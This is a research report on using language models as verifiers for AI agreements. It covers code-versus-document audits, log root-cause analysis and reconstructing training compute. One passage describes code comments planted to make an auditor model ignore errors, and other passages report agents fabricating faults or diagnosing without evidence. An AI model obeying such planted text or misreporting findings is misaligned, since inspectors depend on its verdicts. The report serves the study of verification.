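Checking code against its documents resembles a compliance audit more closely than hunting for security flaws does. Most security flaws are flaws regardless of what is in the program's documents, but whether code breaches an agreement depends on the agreement's text. For example, a script that trains a model without writing a log is a breach only if its owner has declared that every run leaves a log. To judge the script, an auditor has to read the declaration, work out what the code would have to do for the declaration to be true, and compare that with what the code does.

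Researchers have mostly tested models on this task with scientific papers, which describe a method in prose and often come with code meant to implement it.

### An auditor that answers in one word

Agentic Witnessing, a prototype that Rowstron published in April 2026, comes closest to a rehearsal of a confidential inspection. It consists of three programs. The inspecting side has a language-model agent, which Rowstron calls the "Verifier", that has the paper but never sees the code. The code's owner has a program that hands over files on request. The third program, the auditor, is a language-model agent that runs in secure hardware between the other two, reads the code and answers questions about it.

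An audit runs as follows.

1. The owner's program computes a fingerprint of every file, which would change if anyone altered the file, and signs the list. It also sets how many questions the inspecting side may ask (40, for example) and how many times the auditor may request files or searches per question (50, for example).
2. The auditor starts, and both sides check the hardware's signed statement of which program is running.
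3. The inspecting side's agent takes a broad question, such as whether the code implements the paper, and splits it into narrow ones. It chooses each narrow question in light of the previous answer.
4. The auditor lists folders, searches the code and reads files until it can answer "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other output.
5. The auditor and the owner's program add every request and every file to a running record, which both sign. If a file no longer matches its fingerprint, the audit stops.
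6. The inspecting side's agent combines the one-word answers into a verdict on the broad question. The auditor's reasons go into a separate report that only the owner can decrypt.

The signed record is also the main defence against text planted to manipulate the auditor. A company could put a comment in its code telling the auditor to ignore errors, and the auditor might follow the instruction. The design cannot prevent this because the auditor has to read the files, and Rowstron accepts that some attempts may succeed. But the company must plant the text before the audit starts, and the text works only if the auditor reads it, so the record will contain signed proof of the attempt. Rowstron used formal methods to verify that the system cannot issue a clean verdict without that proof in the record.

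This may deter a company that fears a lawsuit. It would deter a state less, because the inspected party keeps the readable record and opens it only if forced to. The inspectors can ask whether the files contain hidden instructions, but the model that answers will have read those instructions too. Rowstron did not test how often hidden instructions would work.

The trial did not test secrecy either, because Rowstron emulated the secure hardware, which the computer's processor lacked, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on remote servers, which received parts of the code. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) argues that secure hardware now supports graphics processors well enough to run large models inside it, but demonstrates this on text documents, not code.

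### Twenty-one codebases, each with a right and a wrong paper

For the main trial, Rowstron chose 21 published research codebases, mostly from computer-systems conferences, and asked five broad questions about each. Two compare the code with its paper: whether the code implements what the paper describes, and whether there is good evidence that the paper's results came from this code. The other three are about the code alone: whether it is complete and tested, whether it is of production or prototype quality, and whether it implements all its cryptography correctly.

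Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. Seven of the 21 needed more than 40 narrow questions to settle the five broad ones, so a limit of 40 per inspection would have stopped them before they finished.

With the right paper, the system answered "yes" to the first question for 18 codebases and to the second for 19. The exceptions looked correct to Rowstron. In the code for ALPS, which decides the order in which a computer runs its tasks, the auditor found the part that chooses the order but not the operating-system changes needed to enforce it.

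Rowstron then paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper. The system answered "no" to both factual questions every time, for a total of 42 answers.

This is an easy test. One paper is about streaming video and another is about running language models on home computers, so a model could reject a pairing of one paper with the other's code from the folder names. A company breaking an agreement would instead submit a description of its own system that was accurate except for one detail. The sample is also small. Even with 21 correct rejections out of 21, the true failure rate could be as high as about 13%.

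Rowstron's audit of the prototype itself was a harder test. An early draft of the paper described a cap on the number of questions and a minimum number of steps the auditor must take before answering, but the code did not have either yet. The system answered that the code "partially" implemented the paper and named both missing features. An inspection would have to find gaps like these, where nearly everything else matches. But this is a single case, and both features were entirely absent. A cap that existed but stopped working under one setting would have been harder to notice.

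In a later audit of the finished prototype, the system answered "yes" although it had not found one of the data structures in the form the paper described. It guessed that the programmer had renamed or reorganised the structure. The guess may well be right, but a "yes" to a broad question can still cover parts the auditor never found.

The system gave two answers about Sarathi-Serve, a program for running language models, that are harder to reconcile. It answered "yes" when asked whether the code implemented the paper, but "no" when asked whether the results came from the code, partly because searches for terms from the paper's central algorithm had found nothing. The system carries nothing over from one broad question to the next, so it could not detect the conflict. If the algorithm was missing, the first answer was wrong.

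### Eighteen answers that should not have changed

The wrong papers also accidentally tested whether the model's answers were stable. Three of the five questions do not involve the paper, so swapping it should not have changed their answers. Yet 18 answers changed between Rowstron's two sets of results, affecting 15 of the 21 codebases.

| Question about the code alone | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
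| Is it complete and tested? | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| Is all its cryptography correct? | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| All three | 18 of 63 (29%) |

The share is 18 of 63 answers, or 29%. Rowstron puts it at less than 20%. Dividing by all 105 answers gives 17%, but that total includes 42 answers to the factual questions, where a wrong paper is supposed to make a difference.

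If each question has one correct answer, at least one of the two answers was wrong whenever they differed. At least 18 of the 126 answers (14%) were therefore wrong, and the true share could be much higher because both runs can give the same wrong answer. Rowstron did not repeat the audits with the same paper, so some of the differences may come from the paper's influence and others from ordinary variation between runs.

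Rowstron considers the changed answers borderline, and the question about cryptography shows how wording can create a borderline case. If a project contains no cryptography, one could defend "yes" because nothing is wrong, "no" because nothing is there to be correct, or "not applicable". The system answered "no" in one run and "yes" in the other for a project called NanoFlow, in which a later check found no cryptography. Asking first whether the code uses any cryptography would have removed the ambiguity.

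Rowstron used Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, for that later check. Rowstron gave it the code, the right papers and the system's verdicts, and told it to answer the questions itself before comparing. It agreed with all 42 factual answers and disputed 11 of the other 63. In three of those 11, it gave the same one-word answer as the system but for different reasons.

Some of the disputes were serious. The system had reported insecure home-made cryptography in a project called bpftime, but Gemini CLI found only correct use of a standard library, which would make the report a false accusation. The system had also called StreamBox's code complete, but Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons.

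Gemini CLI's agreement on the factual questions is weak evidence that the answers were correct, because it used the same underlying model as the system it was checking and had that system's verdicts. A person also had to help it when a codebase was too large. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand, so it is unknown how many of the 18 reported matches between code and paper were correct.

### Smaller mismatches

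*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gathers 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, of a kind that a test using a random wrong paper cannot cover. They come from users' complaints on the code-hosting site GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce results. In one, the paper describes multiplying certain values by one learned number and adding another, but the code first squeezes both learned numbers into the range between 0 and 1. The program runs normally, so only a comparison with the paper would reveal the difference.

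The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 47% of the known real mismatches. The list of known mismatches was incomplete, so the researchers took 20 papers, checked by hand the additional mismatches that three models reported, and added the valid ones. Recall on the longer list was still only 41% to 56%. GPT-5 found 70% of another 543 mismatches that the researchers had planted, but it had written those mismatches itself.

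Models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step that the paper described, because they could look for each step in turn. They had the most trouble when the code did something important that the paper left out, because code contains thousands of details that no paper would mention, and the model has to decide which of them matter. This is worrying for inspections, because a company with something to hide would probably leave it out of its documents.

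The models may also have had information that they would lack when auditing confidential code. When the researchers withheld the paper, the leading models still found about half as many mismatches as they did with it. They could have drawn on notes in the code or on the published paper, if it was in their training data. Recall also fell with longer inputs, and a typical paper and its code totaled only about 57,000 tokens.

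Organising the work better has since raised the scores considerably. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same 92 mismatches, with the work organised in three ways. The number of false reports in the table is calculated from the published precision.

| Arrangement | Mismatches found (of 92) | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 (59%) | 5 |
| Several agents, searching in both directions | 69 (75%) | 24 |
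| The same, with cross-checking and filtering | 74 (80%) | 5 |

In the second and third arrangements, some agents looked for each of the paper's claims in the code, while others looked for each important step of the code in the paper. This helped most with finding details missing from the paper, but also produced many false reports. In the third arrangement, an agent that had the paper corrected the others when they read too much into it, and a filter removed details too minor to belong in a paper. The whole procedure used only 7% more tokens than a single agent.

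Many of the false reports came from vague text. When a paper described a step in general terms, an agent would assume one implementation and report a mismatch if the code used another. Similarly, if a company declares that it "securely logs all training runs", a model might take "securely" to mean encrypted and report a violation when it finds unencrypted logs on a locked-down server.

Honest authors also leave things out of their documents. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 48 biology software projects in *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* and found that the most common cause of mismatch between paper and code was that authors left out details they considered inessential. An inspected party would therefore need to know in advance which details its declaration must include.

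### How often sound code is flagged

Every paper in SciCoQA contains at least one real mismatch, so the benchmark cannot show how often a model would report a mismatch when the code matches the paper. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this using 96 research reports written by AI agents, each with its code. The researchers checked the projects by hand, with help from Claude models. They found inconsistencies between the report and the code in 28 projects and found none in the other 68.

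Three systems, all using GPT-5.4, then judged from the code whether each project contained any inconsistency. The researchers built ReAgent themselves and adapted Static-Audit, an older method. The counts below are calculated from their published accuracy and recall.

| System | Inconsistent projects caught (of 28) | Sound projects wrongly flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 (100%) | 66 (97%) |
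| Codex | 19 (68%) | 47 (69%) |
| ReAgent | 23 (82%) | 16 (24%) |

Codex flagged sound projects about as often as inconsistent ones, so its flags carried almost no information. ReAgent did far better, apparently because it first lists the specific claims in each report and links each one to the relevant code. It still wrongly flagged nearly one in four sound projects.

These rates look much worse than the handful of false reports in the previous table, partly because a single mistaken objection is enough to flag a whole project. If each report contains 20 claims and a model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly disputing each one, it will flag about a third of sound reports (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). A declaration under an agreement would probably contain many claims too, and the risk of a false flag would grow with each one.

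The researchers also reran the experiments. In 33 projects the code reproduced the reported numbers, but in eight of those the code did not match the report. One report credited an improvement to one statistical technique, but the code used another. An inspected party's code could also produce the declared result by an undeclared method, so an inspector would still need to read the code after rerunning it.

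The 96 projects came from a set of 188. The researchers excluded the other 92 because something needed for the check was unavailable, usually a dataset or a saved model. An AI verifier would have had to answer "unsure" on those 92, nearly half the set.

### How the wording changes the verdict

Models reject correct code even when both the program and its description are short. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether small programs met their written requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected between 26% and 62% of the correct programs, depending on the collection of programs and the prompt.

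Some models rejected more programs when asked for more detail. When GPT-4o also had to explain its verdict and propose a fix, it rejected 73% of the correct programs in one collection, up from 26%, and accepted none of the faulty ones, down from 2%. Across all the models, 14% of the wrong rejections relied on an unstated requirement. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and could not run the code, so current agents should do better, though asking them to explain faults may still lead them to report more faults that don't exist.

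*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) varied the rule itself. The models judged whether AI agents had behaved safely, using records of the agents' actions rather than code. Changes such as replacing "any violation" with "clear and significant violations" altered 32% to 71% of the verdicts. Nearly all the altered verdicts moved in the expected direction, so the models were responding to the standard.

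But rewording a rule without changing its meaning also changed up to 9% of verdicts, beyond the normal variation between runs. Moving an exception to a separate list had the largest effect on three of the four small models in the main test. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts changed no more than they normally do between runs, which suggests that better models may not have this problem.

A model can also reach a correct verdict without relying much on the text of the rule. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested five models on compliance questions in 20 fields and reported that many correct verdicts stayed the same when the researchers deleted the rule, replaced it or reversed its meaning. The models were much more sensitive to the rule when the outcome depended on it. Still, a model that judges partly by its general sense of good practice could misjudge compliance with an unusual treaty rule,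 such as a ban on a training method that most developers consider harmless.

Negotiators could reduce the problem by separating rules that a simple program can check from those that need judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives "logs are retained for twenty-four months" as an example of the first kind and "the disclosure is adequate" as an example of the second. Four models, most of them older, sorted obvious cases almost identically but often disagreed about regulatory text. All four tended to treat matters of judgement as simple checks when sorting a set of mechanical-sounding operating rules for an AI agent. More detailed instructions increased agreement among the models but not their accuracy. People should therefore sort the rules themselves before an inspection.

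They would also have to decide whether to give the model all the rules at once or one at a time, since *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that this choice changes models' verdicts.

Seeing the code before working out what a rule requires can also lead a model to misread the rule. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) showed models faulty code and had them turn written requirements into precise statements that a program could check. Some of the statements wrongly approved the faulty code. In more than half of those cases, and in 82% of them for GPT-5.5, the code had misled the model into describing what the code did instead of what the requirement demanded.

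Agentic Witnessing avoids this error because the agent that turns the paper into narrow questions never sees the code. Rowstron suggests also having the code's owner approve each question before the auditor answers it. The owner could then object to a vague question, but could also refuse one that would expose a breach.

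## How well do models analyse logs and find the cause of a failure?

To check that every training run left a complete log, an AI verifier needs both the code, which shows what the program can do, and the logs, which show what happened when it ran. Even correct code can lose records when something else fails during a run. The following seven log lines are from an invented training cluster.

```
02:10:04  storage-2  INFO   scratch volume 91% full
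02:40:11  storage-2  INFO   scratch volume remounted ro
02:40:12  trainer-7  INFO   step 41200 loss 2.113
02:40:15  logger-1   INFO   queue depth 120
05:55:30  logger-1   WARN   queue depth 98000
05:58:02  logger-1   ERROR  buffer full, dropping records
05:58:03  trainer-7  INFO   step 47448 loss 2.054
```

"ro" stands for read-only. From 02:40:11 the logging program could no longer save to that disk, so it held records in memory. More than three hours later it ran out of room and began discarding records, while training continued normally.

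Researchers divide the analysis of such a log into three tasks of increasing difficulty. Parsing sorts raw lines into types of event, so the two "queue depth" lines become one type with a number that varies. Anomaly detection finds the abnormal stretch, which starts at 05:55 in this log. Root-cause analysis identifies what went wrong and when, in this case storage-2 at 02:40:11. The line that reveals the cause has the routine label INFO, so a search for "error" or "warn" would not return it.

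### Sorting lines and spotting odd stretches

LogHub, the older standard test of log parsing, has 2,000 messages from each of 16 systems, but some of its reference answers turned out to be wrong, as *DeepParse* (2026) notes. Its successor, Loghub-2.0, has more than 50 million messages of 3,488 types, according to *MicLog* (2026).

A parser's score depends heavily on whether researchers count messages or message types, and *VarParser* (2026) reports both. Suppose a log has a million lines of 50 types, and ten of those types occur only once. A parser that garbles those ten lines gets 99.999% of the messages right but only 80% of the types. The 80% matters more to an auditor, because the line that explains a failure, like the one about the read-only disk, may occur only once. Parsing errors do less harm than they used to, since current models can also read the raw lines.

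In anomaly detection, a program reads a stretch of log and returns a score or a yes-or-no label, sometimes with the suspicious lines marked. Published scores are high. For example, *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) lists a score of at least 0.95 out of 1 (combining precision and recall) for LogBERT, a small older model that learns what is normal from the kind of log it will be tested on, but it also reports that nearly all published models fail on logs from a new source. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that the gain from model size varied across three public datasets, so a larger model will not necessarily solve the problem.

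An AI verifier would be reading a company's private logs for the first time, so the 0.95 is weak evidence of how well it would do. An anomaly is also different from a violation. If a company broke a rule in the same way throughout a log, no part of it would look odd.

### Naming the cause

Most tests of root-cause analysis use web applications made up of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. Researchers usually break one service on purpose, record what happens across the whole application, and ask a model to find which service caused the failure.

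*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 90 such incidents from eight public datasets. The model received the period of the incident, a healthy period before it, a list of components, and the recorded data. These data included logs, metrics (numbers over time, such as requests per minute) and, in most cases, traces, which show which service called which. GPT-6.1 Sol, working in Codex, named a correct component first in 87.0% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 86.7%. In a typical case, a random guess had about a 3% chance of being right.

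These incidents were clear-cut because the researchers screened 542 and kept only 348. They rejected incidents with several faults, those where trouble had begun before the fault, and those in which neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault.

Scores are much lower when a model has to name every cause and nothing else. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 incidents. A model scores zero if it misses any cause, and if it finds them all, it loses credit for each component it wrongly names. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May, and GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 incidents and counted only exact matches as correct.

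| Test | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | The first component named is a cause | 87% (best) |
| Artificial Analysis | All causes named, with less credit for extra ones | 56% (best) |
| Fang and colleagues | Exactly the right set of causes | 21% (average) |

The tests used different incidents and models, but differences in scoring explain much of the gap between their results. The models that Fang and colleagues tested named at least one correct cause in 76% of cases. One confirmed breach is enough for a compliance verdict, but answering a question such as "which runs lost records?" would require finding every affected run.

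Web services are also an imperfect stand-in for AI hardware. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested 24 root-cause methods, none of which uses a language model, on a cluster of graphics processors that was running a language model. The two methods based on traces largely failed, partly because most of the work happens inside a single service, where ordinary traces do not record it.

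### What the model gets to see

The largest incident Bi and colleagues used has 5.6 million rows of data. At about 20 tokens per row, that is 112 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, so either a program or the model itself has to select what to read.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74% when it answered in a single call from a program's summary of which metrics had changed and which types of log line had appeared. It scored 84% when it wrote its own database queries, and 87% when it wrote and ran its own scripts in Codex.

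One incident in an online shop shows how the choice between scripts and database queries matters. A routing fault stopped requests from reaching the service that tracks stock (`inventory`). That service logged no errors, but the shopping-cart service that depended on it logged many. The smaller GPT-6 Luna used scripts to compare every component before and during the incident. It found the line "Connection refused" in the cart's logs and then confirmed that `inventory` had no activity. When it used database queries instead, it found that requests to `inventory` had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to none.

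Older methods failed on the same incident because their designers had fixed the search in advance. One language-model agent followed a procedure that didn't include reading logs, and it identified the cart as the cause. A statistical method that looked for rising numbers ranked the collapse in requests second to last among 373 measurements. Missing log records are just as easy to overlook. A search for error messages probably wouldn't reveal them, but counting records per hour would.

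A model that can search freely may still miss the relevant evidence. It can overlook an event with an unexpected name, as Codex and Claude Code did with the memory function `nlmsg_new`. It can also ignore a whole kind of record. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tested models on faulty databases, and each model opened the query plans, which show how the database carries out a request, in at most 12% of cases. GPT-5 once blamed the wrong table without opening an incident report that explicitly described the problem.

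In the same tests, models were less accurate when more links separated the symptom from the cause. Accuracy fell towards zero at five links, though few cases were that long. Events far apart in time are also harder to connect if a model reads a log in pieces. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of detecting insider threats, models read a 51-day record through a seven-day window. Two clues three weeks apart never appear in the same window, so a model can connect them only if it takes notes.

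Models also give convincing explanations based on coincidences. In the invented log, the disk was 91% full half an hour before the trouble, and a hasty reader might conclude that it filled up. Later capacity readings would show whether it did, but a model has to think of checking them. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents blamed whichever component produced the most alarming messages. Some agents also created false evidence by testing a connection on the wrong port (a numbered entry point to a program), then mistook the resulting failure for the fault they were looking for.

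More searching tends to help only a little. In tests by Bi and colleagues, higher reasoning settings raised accuracy by only two to four points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. On ITBench-AA, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that kept investigating tended to add side effects of the failure to their list of causes.

### Right answers without the evidence

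A model can name the right cause without finding the evidence for it. To measure this, Wang and colleagues listed the facts needed to prove each of 754 faults in two demonstration applications, allowing for more than one way to prove a fault. They then checked which of these facts the agent had retrieved.

GPT-5 diagnosed 68% of the faults correctly in each of the two applications, but nearly half of those correct diagnoses had incomplete evidence (33% of all cases in one application and 29% in the other). In one typical run, an agent correctly reported that a service was looking for programs with the wrong label, but it had never checked the programs' real labels.

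The researchers read 100 diagnoses from three models that had been classed as correct but unsupported. In 73, the agent stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it guessed from ambiguous evidence. In the other five, it found a valid proof that the researchers had not listed.

Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, still sometimes name the right cause without finding the evidence for it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of seven commercial models tested by Kwok and colleagues, named the right cause in 69% of cases. In 59% of cases it also opened at least half of the records linking the cause to the symptom, which was the study's lenient standard for evidence. Fang and colleagues found a similar gap. Their models named a correct cause in 76% of cases but could trace a valid path from it to the symptom in only 62%.

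The agent software affects how complete a model's evidence is more than whether its answer is correct. When Wang and colleagues moved the open-weight model GLM-5.1 from a basic loop to Codex, its accuracy on the harder application rose from 55% to 67%, while the share of cases with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81%.

The inspecting party could not tell from the verdict alone whether the model had proved its finding or made a lucky guess, but a sealed system like Agentic Witnessing already records every file the model requests. The parties could agree on which records a finding must be based on, and an ordinary program could reject any verdict the model reached without opening them. This check would not show that the model had understood the records. In about a fifth of cases, Qwen3-14B, a small model, collected all the necessary evidence but still gave the wrong diagnosis.

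### Finding the faulty step in an agent's record

An AI agent's record of messages and commands is also a log, and several benchmarks test whether a model can find the step where a failed agent went wrong. In 2025, the first results on one of them, Who&When, were 26% and 9% on its two halves. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) raised those results to 46% and 29% by tracing which steps depended on which.

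Finding the cause of a failure is much harder in longer records. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 naturally occurring failures, in records averaging 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly hotel price for the price of two nights, and later checks corrected a different sum but missed this error. Using the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the exact faulty step in 3% to 13% of the records, compared with 30% to 36% on Who&When, whose records average 22 steps. The paper's own method, which summarises the record in segments and then rereads the original text of the suspicious steps, found it in 24%.

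More capable models also do worse on long records than on short ones. In *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code scored 60 out of 100 on one measure for short customer-service records and 37 for longer coding records.

Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. When two people independently marked the same long record, they chose the same step only 40% of the time. Agents also often make several mistakes, so the idea of a single decisive step is partly artificial. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the TRAIL benchmark has 841 marked errors in 148 records. A compliance rule would usually define the event more precisely than "the step where things went wrong".

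High scores in this field need scrutiny. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step as the cause of failure, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks where that rule did best. In their own collection of failed runs, replaying the agent's actions confirmed a decisive step in only 11% of cases. For the rest, they used the point where the agent gave up as the correct answer, and that point comes at or near the end. On the confirmed cases, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

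Artificial errors can also be easy to spot. To build the benchmark Who&When Pro, researchers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program that compares words and word fragments without using a language model. It found 91% of the inserted errors but only 27% of the natural errors in another benchmark. Some of the drop occurred because the natural records were about four times as long and there were far fewer of them to learn from. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found the same pattern within one benchmark, where a program that read each turn in isolation did better than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. A test made of planted violations could likewise overstate how well an AI verifier finds natural ones.

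### A log whose problem nobody has pointed out

In nearly all of these tests, the model is told that something failed, and in many it is given further information, whereas an AI verifier would often start with no sign that anything was wrong. The scripts that did so well in Bi and colleagues' study compared the incident with the healthy period before it, and the researchers had supplied both periods. A model checking a year of logs would first have to find the incident.

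Kwok and colleagues measured how much a precise description of the symptom helps a model find the cause of a failure. When they hid the logs but kept the description precise, the model they tested found the cause nearly as often as before. When they also made the description vague, the model's accuracy fell.

Naagarajan and Streif gave Mistral-24B, a fairly small model, 660 records of customer-service agents' runs and asked whether each run had succeeded. It answered "failed" for 99% of them. That was usually correct, because 596 of the runs had failed, but its answers distinguished successful runs from failed ones no better than chance. The test was partly unfair, because success depended on the final state of a database that the model could not see.

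The 24% from LongRCA Bench is probably the best available guide to how often a model would locate an unannounced problem in a long log, because the failures arose naturally and nobody told the model where to look. The figure may be too high for an inspection, because the model was told that each run had failed. It may be too low because DeepSeek-V4-Flash is far from the strongest current model, and because the verifier would know from an agreement's rules what kind of event to look for. Nobody has measured the net effect. The 87% from Bi and colleagues is a better guide to how well a model would answer a follow-up question about a period already identified as suspicious.

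The closest evidence on false alarms comes from *FaulT-Bench* (2026), which gave agents complaints about computer networks that were working properly. Three agents reported a fault anyway in 11%, 16% and 24% of the runs they answered. They had correctly established that the complaint was baseless, but kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to blame. The agent with the most built-in diagnostic skills did this most often. A precise rule might help, because the model would know when to stop.

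## Can a model reconstruct what a training run did?

A company's training run can break an agreement even if it has no technical problems. To check for this, an AI verifier has to work out from the code and logs the model's size, the amount of data and compute used, the weights training started from, and the type of training. The verifier can calculate some of these, but has to interpret the evidence to determine others.

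### What a training log reveals

| Record | What a program can calculate | What needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Number of parameters, tokens per step | Whether a later command overrode a setting |
| Error value (loss) at each step | Number of steps, size of any sudden jump | Whether a jump came from new data, a fault or a changed setting |
| Time per step | Speed, length of any gaps | What the chips did during the gaps |
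| List of data files | Tokens from each source | What a vaguely named file contains |
| Checkpoints | Where the run stopped and resumed | Whether two branches from one checkpoint count as one run |
| Hardware readings | Energy used, hours of activity | Whether the activity was training |

Calculating a model's size is mostly arithmetic, but a common estimate can be too low for small models. For a transformer, the standard design for language models, the estimate is 12 × the number of layers × the square of the width (how many numbers represent each token). With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this gives 64 billion parameters. The estimate leaves out the tables that convert words into numbers and back, which make up a large part of a small model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test model with 8 layers and a width of 1,024. The estimate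 gives 101 million parameters, but the model has 168 million. An auditor with the code can count the parameters exactly.

The amount of training data is the number of steps times the tokens per step. A run of 937,500 steps at 16 million tokens each covers 15 trillion tokens if the batch size stayed constant. Developers often change the batch size during a run, so the auditor has to check the log for changes.

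A training run that branches has two possible token totals. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, saves a checkpoint, and trains two separate models from it on 2 trillion more tokens each. Each finished model has learned from 12 trillion tokens, but the company has paid for training on 14 trillion. Both numbers are in the log, and the agreement has to specify which one counts.

The formula for training compute changes between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The usual six operations per parameter per token apply to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Two of the six process the token, and the other four work out how to correct the model. Correction takes about twice as much computing as processing (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program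 scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing takes only two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may train on just some of the answers.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens and trains on a quarter of them. The total is 70 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹² + 6 × 0.25 × 10¹²) = 2.45 × 10²³ operations. An auditor who counted six operations per parameter for every token would get 4.2 × 10²³, which is 71% too high. Counting only the tokens used for training would give 1.05 × 10²³, less than half the true figure. The start of reinforcement learning usually shows up in the log as a new quantity, such as average reward, but the names vary by company.

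According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a sealed computer can later check a calculation by repeating it exactly if it has the model's weights and a record of the hardware type, the software versions, the size of each batch, and how the developer split the model across chips.

### Eleven days of work in a 25-day log

The facts an auditor can calculate should agree with one another. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 16,384 chips. (Meta used that many for its largest Llama 3 model, as Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMPrism*.) The training needs

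6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Each chip, an Nvidia H100, is rated at a maximum of 989 trillion operations a second. Real runs reach only part of that speed, a share called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 16,384 chips performs 16,384 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would finish the run in about 972,000 seconds, or 11 days.

But the log covers 25 days, so either utilisation was near 18% or the chips also did other work. At 40% utilisation for the full 25 days, they would have performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 7.7 × 10²⁴ more than the run accounts for. That surplus is enough to train the same model on another 18 trillion tokens. If it belonged to this run, the run would exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations.

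A logged utilisation of 18% would not be enough to distinguish a slow network from a second program using the chips more than half the time. Training programs generally calculate utilisation from the model's size and the time per step, so either cause would produce the same figure.

Low utilisation isn't suspicious in itself either. Huang and Gu (2026), in *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale*, print log lines from training runs on chips made by AMD. In one run on 192 chips, a step took 30.3 seconds, each chip averaged 208 trillion operations a second, and utilisation was 8.3%. (An auditor can work out from the same line that the step took 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and that the program assumed a top speed of 2,500 trillion per chip.)

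The time per step narrows down the possibilities. With 16 million tokens per step, each step should take 1.04 seconds at 40% utilisation. If the logged steps took about that long, training took 11 days and the other 14 days were gaps. If they took 2.3 seconds, something slowed the whole run.

Gaps often have innocent causes. After a crash, a run repeats everything since its last checkpoint. A run that saves every two hours and crashes 100 times repeats about 100 hours of work, or four days, and the log will show the repeated step numbers twice. To account for the remaining ten days, the auditor would need records from the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. Those records would show whether the chips were waiting for repairs or running something else.

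If every step was slow, the auditor has to look for a fault large enough to explain it. In one of Huang and Gu's cases, bad network connections on four of 24 machines slowed training by 23%. A fault that size would stretch an 11-day run to just under 15 days, so it would not explain 25 days. The auditor would then look for signs of a second program, such as unexplained memory use or checkpoints that belong to no declared run.

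Power readings may not help much in telling the two explanations apart. In the AMD run with 8.3% utilisation, the chips still drew about 900 watts each, close to the 916 watts in two of the other cases. A chip drawing that much power could be doing twice the declared work, or doing the declared work inefficiently.

An ordinary program can and should do all the arithmetic, since it will not make arithmetic mistakes. The language model's job is to find the right numbers, notice when a setting changed halfway through the run, and decide which explanation the other records support.

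### Judging the work from hardware readings

Hausenloy and Li have built a language-model inspector for part of this job. According to Cankaya's *System overview*, the inspector is a version of Claude with added tools. It reads a recording of a chip's power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature, then returns a verdict, its confidence and the readings it relied on. In a demonstration, it judged how large a model was and whether the chips were training the model or only running it (inference). Cankaya gives no accuracy figure, so we can't tell from the demonstration how often the inspector would be right.

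Much simpler programs can already detect training accurately, which sets a high standard for a language model. Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the data-centre B200. They took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many small decision trees, to tell training from other work. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.1% of the other work as training. Accuracy was nearly as high with five seconds of readings as with 30.

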